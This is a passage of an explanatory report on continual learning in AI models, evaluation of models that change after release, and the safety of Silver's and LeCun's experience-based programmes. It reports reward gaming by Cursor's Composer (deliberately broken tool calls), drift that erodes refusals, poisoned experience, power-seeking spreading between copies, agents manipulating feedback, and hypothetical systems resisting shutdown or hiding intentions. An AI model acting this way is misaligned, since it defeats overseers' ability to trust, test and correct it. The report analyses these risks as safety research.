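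### Why new training damages old skills

Different skills in a neural network share many of the same weights. If a developer trains a model only on invoices, the algorithm changes whichever weights reduce the error on invoices, including some that the model needs for French or chemistry. The new examples contain no French, so the measured error doesn't reflect the damage. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining mostly avoids it by mixing subjects, but a model that keeps learning while in use gets its examples in whatever order the tasks arrive.

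One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing important weights:

total error = error on new examples + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ is a weight, *w*ᵢ* is its old value and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on it. A large λ protects old skills but leaves little room to learn, and a small λ does the opposite. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, though this takes more computation. A model that can work out from its context which task it is doing may also be able to protect old skills by limiting an update to the weights that matter for that task. Chan tested this possibility in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference.

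### Memories that update during use

Test-time training puts a small network inside the larger model and keeps training it while the model processes input. For each token, a layer computes a key *k* and a value *v*, as in attention. The software then adjusts the weights of the small network *M* to bring its output for *k* closer to *v*, reducing the error ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖². This resembles the fixed-size memory in hybrid models, but a network holds the information instead of a grid of numbers.

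Google's *Titans* (2025) adds the principle that surprising events should be more memorable. In simplified form, the update is:

*S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − *r*∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

1. The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory predicted badly, so a surprising token changes the memory more. The step size *r* scales this change.
2. The factor η carries over part of the previous change, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprise.
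3. The factor α fades old contents to make room for new ones.

The model learns in training how to set all three factors based on the input. Attention over a short stretch of recent text handles exact recall. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design to reinforcement learning, reports that adding the forgetting and carry-over steps to plain test-time training made it better at finding facts in long texts. But *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original results are hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

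*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the rest of the network. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, but the other weights never change after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Its design, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at several speeds. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the model can partly recover what they lose from the slow blocks, which keep knowledge longer.

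| Test (per cent correct) | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | not given |
| Finding a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Finding the right line among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

Hope beat the transformer on general language tests but was much worse at exact recall unless it kept full attention. None of these tests measures lasting learning. In a more relevant experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context did far worse than when it had learned each language alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost closed that gap. In another, Hope versions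 of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned new categories of text more accurately than elastic weight consolidation and two other baselines.

These results are promising, but they come from small models and from the team that designed the method. They cover a few tasks in sequence, whereas an employee learns thousands of things over several years. The self-updating memories that Behrouz and colleagues describe also start each new text from values set in training, so a developer would have to save the changed weights between jobs to make the learning last.

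### Retraining on what users do

The coding company Cursor has taken a simpler route with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests whether the model has become worse, and releases the new version if the tests go well.

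In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as people type, changed more after similar training. Cursor reports that Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

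Composer's weights are fixed while each version is in use, and everyone gets the same update, so it doesn't learn individual customers' habits. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom similarly distinguishes continual learning from a monthly release retrained on successful coding sessions. The start-up Trajectory comes closer to individual learning. According to Inc. Russia, its platform lets customers connect an open-weight model to their own work software and retrain it automatically on feedback. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models about contracts and company valuations.

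Retraining can also add facts. Georgia Tech researchers invented news events for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have learned them already, and used another language model to write training articles and questions about them. Inc. Russia reports that a Llama 3.1 model trained this way answered 73.67 per cent of questions correctly, against 63.32 per cent for one of the best alternatives. The figures for Gemma 3 were 79.07 and 53.73 per cent. An ordinary database search still worked better for exact numbers, such as the wind speed in an invented hurricane.

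A model can edit its own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights tried to make itself better at mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on problems it hadn't seen. But it submitted only three edits in the eight sessions that used the same procedure, and one of them made no significant difference. The three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

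### Did developers solve it in 2026?

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

By late November 2026, the leading companies were still freezing each model's weights at release, and start-ups were still raising money to develop models that keep learning. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes one of these start-ups, Noeri, as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen". If Douglas meant a model that learns a job as a new employee does, there is no public sign that he was right.

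He looks closer to right if notes count as learning. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, a forum post that collects forecasts, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who said that when he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a new project, it looked through his old ones, found a problem he had met two months earlier and took it into account. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that notes and context would be good enough, partly because anything a customer's model learned in its weights would have to be relearned whenever a better model came out.

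Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees about the hardest work. In another forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, he argues that a system would have to change its weights to invent whole new fields, because notes can't replace centuries of knowledge missing from its training. He doubts that language models could do this even if their weights did change. Both views could be right, since few jobs involve inventing new fields.

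Forecasts of when AI systems will learn on the job as people do vary widely. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median date of 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at 50 per cent by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems that can program to speed up research. That October, the researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take about a decade, until around 2035, to fix the lack of such learning and several other weaknesses. In a small survey of safety researchers, five of the seven who answered thought it less than 50 per cent likely that AI systems that keep learning would be widespread within three years.

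### What a test covers once the model changes

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, drawn from the conditions in which customers will use the model, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit is useful, although a rate just below it would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million jobs.

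The limit holds only for the version and the conditions that the developer tested. If 1,000 shops each had a copy that learned separately, the developer would need 3 million tests to support the same claim about every copy. If each copy changed every five hours, as Composer can, the developer would need 14.4 million tests a day.

Spreading the original 3,000 tests across the copies, three to each, wouldn't reliably catch a faulty copy. If every copy passed, the results would show that the average failure rate was below about 0.1 per cent, but a copy that failed half the time would still have a one in eight chance of passing its three tests.

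The copies share an origin, so the original tests remain relevant to some extent. Their relevance depends on what the copies have learned since, and the number of altered weights is a poor guide to this. The Rio Times describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of its weights.

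Notes cause a milder version of the same problem. An agent with months of notes may act differently from a new one, and testers would find it hard to invent months of realistic notes before release.

### How later learning could do harm

#### Drift

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behavior, so it can lose them as it learns. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in to anyone who objects, including the few without a legitimate reason. Its earlier test results then no longer apply, even though nobody has attacked it.

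That example is hypothetical, but Composer did learn unwanted behaviour from real use. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A slow change in honesty would be harder to notice than a fall in edits.

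An agent's aims could shift too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. The post also suggests that an agent might reflect on conflicts between its goals and save its conclusions, which would shape its later work. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in the first such systems able to do most of the world's paid work.

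#### Poisoned experience

Someone could also corrupt what an agent learns. A dishonest supplier might send the shop a long series of invoices, each with an error too small to question, until the agent treats such errors as normal. When a customer retrains a model today, the developer can screen the whole set of examples at once. A model that learns as it works receives examples one at a time, so a filter may not flag any of them.

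The same method could teach a model dangerous material that its developer had removed from the pretraining data. This would raise the risk of misuse, whereas drift mainly raises the risks of accidents and loss of control.

#### Lessons that spread

Copies of an AI system that learn separately are hard to test, but a mistake one copy learns stays with that copy. If copies share notes or weight updates, as a fleet of robots might, one copy's mistake can spread to all the others. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that a desire for lasting influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on to later copies, while most other aims provide no such reason. Nobody has shown this happening in a deployed system that keeps learning, but coding agents already share instruction files, which could pass values from one agent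 to another.

#### Undoing a bad update

If an agent stores what it learns as written notes, an operator can delete a bad note, provided someone finds it. zby's *Continual Learning in Token Space* summarises the advantages of text: people can compare versions, restore an old one or remove a single entry. If the learning is stored in the model's weights, the operator can restore a saved version, but this also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. The operator also has to know when the trouble began, and after months of gradual drift there may be no clear date. Neither method reverses what the agent has already done or taught to other systems.

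Storing what an agent learns as text is riskier in one respect than storing it in weights, because the agent could copy its notes elsewhere and start a new agent with them, without having to steal a large file of weights.

### What people would gain

A model that stops learning at release can keep making the same mistake however often a shop owner corrects it. A model that kept learning could stop after the first few corrections. It could also pick up local knowledge that no general training set contains, such as which supplier reuses invoice numbers. Developers could teach it about recent events without paying to build a new model from scratch.

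Learning after release also has safety benefits. If an agent behaves badly in a situation its developer hadn't foreseen, the developer could correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next release. If the agent keeps readable notes, monitors could check those as well as its chain of thought. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better. The learning that erodes refusals could instead strengthen them, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses what the agent learns.

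### Retesting, versions and limits

Cursor's practice suggests dividing continuous learning into numbered versions and testing each before release. This gives testers a fixed version to test again, but a five-hour cycle leaves time only for automated tests. A company could use quick tests for routine updates and save slower expert tests for larger changes.

That requires a way to decide which changes are large. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and retesting it automatically if it exceeds the limit. One possible measure of drift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to any set of responses. If this distance averages at most 0.05 percentage points across the tested conditions, an update can raise the failure rate by no more than that, so a failure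 rate capped at 0.1 per cent before the update could reach at most 0.15 per cent after it. This standard is very hard to meet for long answers, because a change of 0.05 points at each of 1,000 tokens could add up to about 39 points. Developers would probably have to track narrower measures, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could also check those features after every update. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. It also warns that a model could learn to pass the tests by taking them repeatedly. Running the tests on a separate copy with learning switched off would reduce that risk.

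Limiting what a model may learn would prevent some problems before testing. A developer could store lasting lessons as text, which *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours, or allow changes only in a separate part of the network. It could also hold back each weight update until a monitor has approved the output that led to it. The model would then learn nothing from rejected outputs, not even how to get past the monitor. These limits may make the model somewhat less capable, and anyone running an open-weight model could ignore them.

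### When EU guidance counts a modified model as new

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

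Ordinary retraining falls far short of this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a company that retrained a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of customers' records would use about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, about one-eightieth of even the lower threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

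The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later training by that provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so a developer could update its model every day for five years and it would still count as one model. This keeps the developer responsible, but it doesn't establish when old test results stop being valid. A measured fall in refusals or rise in dangerous capabilities would be a better trigger for retesting than the amount of computation, since a small amount of training can change the behaviour that matters.

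## What if AI learns from experience more than from human text?

An AI system that keeps learning after release would usually still start from a model trained on human writing. Two well-funded research programmes aim to make that writing much less important. David Silver, who played a central part in building the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, wants agents to learn mostly by trial and error. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and to choose actions by predicting their effects. Neither programme has produced a rival to frontier language models. The safety of both designs depends on goals that nobody yet knows how to specify.

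### Rewards from the world

Silver set out his argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They divide recent AI into three eras (summarised in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). In their account, AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation, GPT-3 began an era of human data, and the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that earned a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by repeatedly attempting proofs, which a formal proving system checked.

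Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from months or years of continuous experience, rather than the short conversations a chatbot has. The agents would act on the world directly, plan by predicting the consequences, and receive rewards based on what actually happened. The change in rewards matters most for safety. If the shop's agent proposed a way to get customers to pay on time, ordinary training with human feedback would have a person read the proposal and rate it. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the reward could instead be the fall in overdue payments three months later. The agent could then discover a method that the rater would have rejected, whether wrongly or for good reason.

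Many such signals exist in the world, including profit, exam results and energy consumption. But an agent that pursued only one of them would make a poor general assistant, so the essay sketches a two-level scheme. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

1. A user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network selects measurements that bear on the goal and combines them into a reward. For fitness, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
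3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes the combination.

A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of independent learning.

### Predicting states instead of words or pixels

LeCun's programme centres on a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. In 2022 he proposed building one with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of a scene. That description can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as where every blade of grass will be in a field on a windy day. A language model predicts the next token, and many video models predict pixels, which requires them to guess such details.

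The best-documented test is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), in which LeCun's former team at Meta trained a network with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step works as follows.

1. Software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, known as representations.
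3. A smaller network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the hidden patches.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, which gives the correct answers.
5. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the estimates closer to those answers.

In symbols, training reduces

error = ‖*P*(*m*, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

where *x* is the visible part of the clip, *y* is the whole clip, *m* marks the hidden positions, *P* is the predictor and *E* is the encoder. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, counted only for hidden patches. The network could cheat by giving every clip the same representation, because the error would then be zero. To prevent this, the weights of the second encoder, *Ē*, are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the algorithm doesn't adjust them directly.

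Both networks are transformers, so a JEPA changes what a transformer learns to predict and doesn't need a new kind of network.

Watching video doesn't teach the model what its own actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The predictor learned to estimate the next frame's representation from the action and the earlier frames. The training used no labels for the task or for whether an attempt succeeded.

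The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, can control an arm with a simple planning loop.

1. The encoder processes the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. The planner samples 800 possible actions, and the world model predicts the result of each.
3. The planner gives each action a cost, which is the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal.
4. It samples new actions close to the cheapest ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
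5. The arm makes the chosen move, the camera takes a new image and the loop starts again.

### Results with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns to copy recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot data. The table averages ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

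| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With only twenty trials, a result of 80 per cent is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. The arm also did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it, so the details of each test matter. Even so, the advantage over Octo is too large and too consistent to be luck.

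In one laboratory, the researchers also tested Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos never picked up and placed the cup successfully, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in eight trials out of ten. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many candidate actions, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. Over the 18 steps of an attempt, planning took about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and would take 72 minutes with Cosmos.

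The tasks were short, and the researchers gave the system a good deal of help. They tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied a picture of the final goal and two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Without the two intermediate pictures, the system would have to plan much further ahead, and its prediction errors would build up. The number of possible sequences to search would also grow exponentially, reaching 10¹⁸ with only ten choices at each of 18 steps.

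### What the two start-ups have raised and shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and couldn't release a product within three months. The company wants to work with manufacturers, robotics companies and biomedical firms, but LeCun hasn't given a definite date for its first world model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

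AMI Labs has since revealed little about its progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September. So V-JEPA 2 remains the best public guide to what the approach can do. Michael Rabbat, who was on the paper's core team, now leads AMI's work on world models.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised even more: $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and a UK state fund for AI (Welingelichte Kringen, *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*). In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power from Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it had hired six experienced people as "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).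 It has apparently published no results. AlphaZero and AlphaProof, both from Google DeepMind, are evidence that Silver's method works where a program can judge every attempt, but no one has shown that it works as well in the open world.

### LeCun's case for safety by design

LeCun thinks language models are intrinsically unsafe because they imitate the people who wrote their training text and have no objectives. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him disagreeing with the researcher Yoshua Bengio, who would prefer advanced systems without goals. LeCun wants systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. LeCun (2024) describes such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

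An advantage of the proposal is that it would make a system's goals easier to inspect and change than they are now. Fine-tuning makes a language model less likely to produce harmful output, but the model contains no list of its goals that an engineer could read. A planner like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC scores each option with an explicit formula, which an engineer can read and change without retraining the world model. Those scores also determine what the arm does, whereas a language model's chain of thought may leave out the real reason for its answer.

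In the version that LeCun (2023) presented, the planner minimises the cost of the task together with a guardrail cost that the system can't change. A simple way to combine them is

total cost = task cost + *w* × harm cost

where *w* is the weight that the designer gives to harm. Suppose the shop's agent has two plans for removing duplicate sales. Plan A deletes everything that looks like a duplicate, which is quick but destroys some genuine records. Plan B checks each record with the owner.

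| Plan | Task cost | Harm cost | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The planner chooses A when 2 + 3*w* is less than 6, that is, when *w* is below 4/3. A guardrail of this kind weighs harm against other goals, so the system will cause harm if the benefit is large enough.

A higher weight rules out plan A but can't correct a mistake in the harm estimate. Suppose plan C has a task cost of 1 and an estimated harm of 0.5, but its true harm is 10. If *w* is 2, the planner calculates a total cost of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, well below plan B's. The planner would reject plan C only if *w* exceeded 10, and a weight that high would also make it reject many useful plans that carried a small risk.

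A more powerful search makes this problem worse. If one plan in 10,000 has a badly underestimated harm, a planner that checks 800 independent plans has about an 8 per cent chance of finding one. If it checks 8,000, the number V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates for each move, the chance is about 55 per cent. With a million plans it is almost certain. Because the planner searches for plans with low estimated harm, it tends to pick those whose harm the model has underestimated.

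### How a hard limit would differ

LeCun's later descriptions sound more like a hard limit than a penalty that a plan's benefits could outweigh. Crest Africa quotes him as saying that such a system could act only towards its objectives, "subject to guardrails". With a hard limit, the planner would discard every plan whose estimated harm exceeded a threshold, then choose the best-scoring plan from the rest. If the threshold were 1, it would discard plan A, however much time A saved.

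But plan C would still pass, because its estimated harm is 0.5. A hard limit prevents the planner from trading harm for speed, but it relies on the same world model and the same measure of harm. The designer must also choose the threshold. Almost every action carries some risk, so a limit of zero would stop a robot from carrying tea past a person. The system also needs something safe to do when no plan passes. This is harder for a robot lifting a patient, which can't simply let go, than for one sorting boxes, which can stop.

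V-JEPA 2-AC has a simpler hard limit. Assran and colleagues capped each move of the robot arm at about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger moves and the model predicted their results less reliably. The cap doesn't depend on any estimate of harm, so it holds even when the model predicts badly. But the arm could still knock over a glass ten centimetres away, or cross the table in several moves. Engineers can enforce limits on distance, force or spending fairly easily, whereas limits on injury or deception would require a learned model to judge what is happening.

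### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning more than on language models. Unlike them, he thinks nobody knows how to make such systems safe. He has made similar arguments against both programmes.

In LeCun's 2022 paper, a fixed module called the Intrinsic Cost supplies the system's basic drives. It might make the system dislike pain and hunger, enjoy new experiences, and find human joy and praise rewarding. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that some of these drives would work against human control. If a low battery counts as hunger, a capable system that expects people to refuse to recharge it has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Byrnes doesn't think removing hunger would solve the problem, because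 almost any long-term goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives a system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources.

He also doubts that the social drives would produce kindness. The paper doesn't specify how to build them, so he supposes that people would rate video clips for joy, praise and pain, and that developers would train a scoring network on the ratings and then freeze it. A system could then score highly by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it. Freezing the network would stop its standards from drifting but would also preserve its mistakes. The system would also need a second network to estimate how its plans would score in the long term, and that network could be wrong about plans unlike those it was trained on.

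Silver's case for safety is that rewards could adapt. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being. If it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would notice and choose a different combination of rewards. He says this still needs an enormous amount of research.

Feedback of this kind could correct many ordinary errors. Byrnes objects that an agent would have an incentive to manipulate the feedback itself. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for user satisfaction could pressure the user to report being satisfied. He interprets the two-level scheme as a way to choose weights for perhaps 100 measurements, though he admits he may have misread it. If every weighted combination is dangerous when an agent maximises it hard enough, a better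 way to choose the weights won't help.

Short-term rewards would give an agent less reason to seek power, since it would gain nothing from a plan that only produced results a year later. But Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue goals over long periods, and Byrnes agrees that this is probably necessary for human-level AI.

A deeper disagreement is over whether developers can fix problems as they find them. LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets and cars, which engineers keep improving but never finally solve. Byrnes accepts that this approach works today, when developers can train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. He thinks it will fail once a system can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off and hide its intentions, which a faulty jet engine can't do.

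One commenter replied that developers might have to solve reward cheating before they could build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to remove the cheating that hurts a product, so commercial success wouldn't prove that the harder problem was solved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's design that might answer Byrnes's objections, so the question is still open.

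Byrnes's criticism of the plans is better supported than his prediction of what would follow. Neither programme has published a cost or reward function and given good reason to believe that it would stay safe under strong optimisation, which is a serious gap for companies that hope to build superintelligence. Byrnes bases his prediction, that such systems would almost certainly be callous by default, on how learning algorithms work and on people who lack social drives. Nobody can test it yet because no system of this kind is nearly capable enough; a robot arm that moves 13 centimetres at a time, for example, has little scope for deception.

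### What would be lost without human text

Pretraining on text teaches a model to imitate people. If people in the training text usually apologise after a mistake, the model becomes more likely to write an apology after a mistake. A system that learns from video discovers that people apologise, but it needs some further reason to do so itself. Byrnes therefore treats kind behaviour from today's language models as some evidence that they aren't secretly indifferent to people. Kind behaviour from an agent trained only on rewards would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have learned only that kindness earns rewards.

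Training on human text also helps AI systems interpret incomplete instructions. A shop owner can tell a language model to tidy the accounts "without losing anything important", and the model can infer roughly what she means. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that poorly specified goals will become a serious problem again in the next paradigm because reward functions are written in code. A developer could bring human concepts back by having a language model read the instruction and assign the reward, but the agent might then learn to produce results that fool the language model.

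A pure planner would produce no readable reasoning. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each frame as a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 numbers. An overseer can see the goal image and the scores of the possible actions, but can't tell from them why the model expects a particular result. Cosmos at least produces video that a person could watch. Developers could train another network to turn V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions into pictures, but that network might add details that the predictions didn't contain.

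These losses would mainly increase the risk of accidents and loss of control. Some kinds of misuse might become harder, since a system that has never read about weapons can't repeat what others have written about them. That protection would weaken if the system could discover dangerous methods by experimenting.

### What experience could add

Text is a poor source of physical skill. A manual can explain how to hold a cup, but a robot also has to adjust its grip as the cup moves. V-JEPA 2-AC learned useful control from less than 62 hours of robot video because its encoder had already learned about motion from ordinary video. If this also works at larger scale, robots could learn new jobs in homes, hospitals and factories without thousands of demonstrations of each one.

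Learning from experience could also take AI beyond what people already know, which is its main attraction for Silver. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human examples. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a new result even if nobody understands how the system found it, so people can benefit from the result without trusting the system.

Progress will probably depend on how quickly and reliably AI systems get feedback on their attempts. A machine that attempts a problem once per second can make a million attempts in less than 12 days. If 1,000 robots each made one attempt per day, they would need almost three years. Mathematics and programming are therefore likely to benefit sooner than medicine or public policy, where an attempt can take years and a bad one can hurt people.

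In those slower fields, people would also find it harder to judge an unfamiliar strategy before using it. Byrnes writes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that humans don't understand, while some of Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind have been developing a training method called MONA partly to avoid such strategies. The ability to find them could produce a new medicine, but it could also produce a plan whose harmful purpose nobody noticed.

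### Could language models absorb both methods?

In July 2026, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that they will become more useful for programming and many other tasks, and denies only that they will reach human-level intelligence. Some researchers at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to advance much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

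Developers of language models have already adopted part of Silver's programme. They train the models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Cursor retrains Composer on how customers react to its code. Language models can also use LeCun's methods. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined model set records for models with about 8 billion weights on several tests of video understanding, including 84 per cent on PerceptionTest. The researchers also want future versions of the robot planner to accept goals in ordinary language instead of pictures.

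Building an agent on a language model gives it a large head start, because its first attempts are already roughly sensible. An agent that learned only from experience would have to fail many times to reach that point, and some of those failures would be expensive or dangerous. But Silver and Sutton argue that human data also reduces exploration, so a system that starts from it may never find better methods that no person has tried. This could matter in a field like mathematics, where a system can try many approaches quickly and safely. For most work, systems that learn from both text and experience seem much more likely by 2036 than systems that make little use of text.

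A model trained on both human text and experience would keep only some of the safety benefits of human text. Byrnes notes that language models have shown small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour as reinforcement learning has contributed more to their abilities. A model trained on human text for months and then trained for years to increase profits would retain the concept of honesty, but it might have learned that honesty often doesn't increase profits. The share of a model's training that rewards results would be a better guide to risk than whether it was still called a language model.

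In a robot that combines a language model with a separate planner, the model might write "put the cup on the shelf", and the planner would then work out the movements in numbers. A monitor that read only the text would find nothing wrong, even if the planner had chosen a path too close to a child.

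## How long will AI systems work without supervision?

The best AI agents can sometimes finish a job that would take a skilled person two working days. But early in 2026, a typical run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or the user stepped in. People have since given agents more freedom, and developers rely heavily on them in their own work. If present trends hold, between 2028 and 2030 agents could succeed 99% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two days. Whether people should leave agents unsupervised that long also depends on how much damage a failure could do.

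### Ability and permission

An agent's ability comes mainly from its model, but the people who deploy it decide how much it may do alone. The shop owner could let her agent correct the accounts overnight, or make the same agent ask her before every entry. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) sorts such arrangements into five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the shop's agent would work |
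|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent plan and do the work together, and she can take over at any point |
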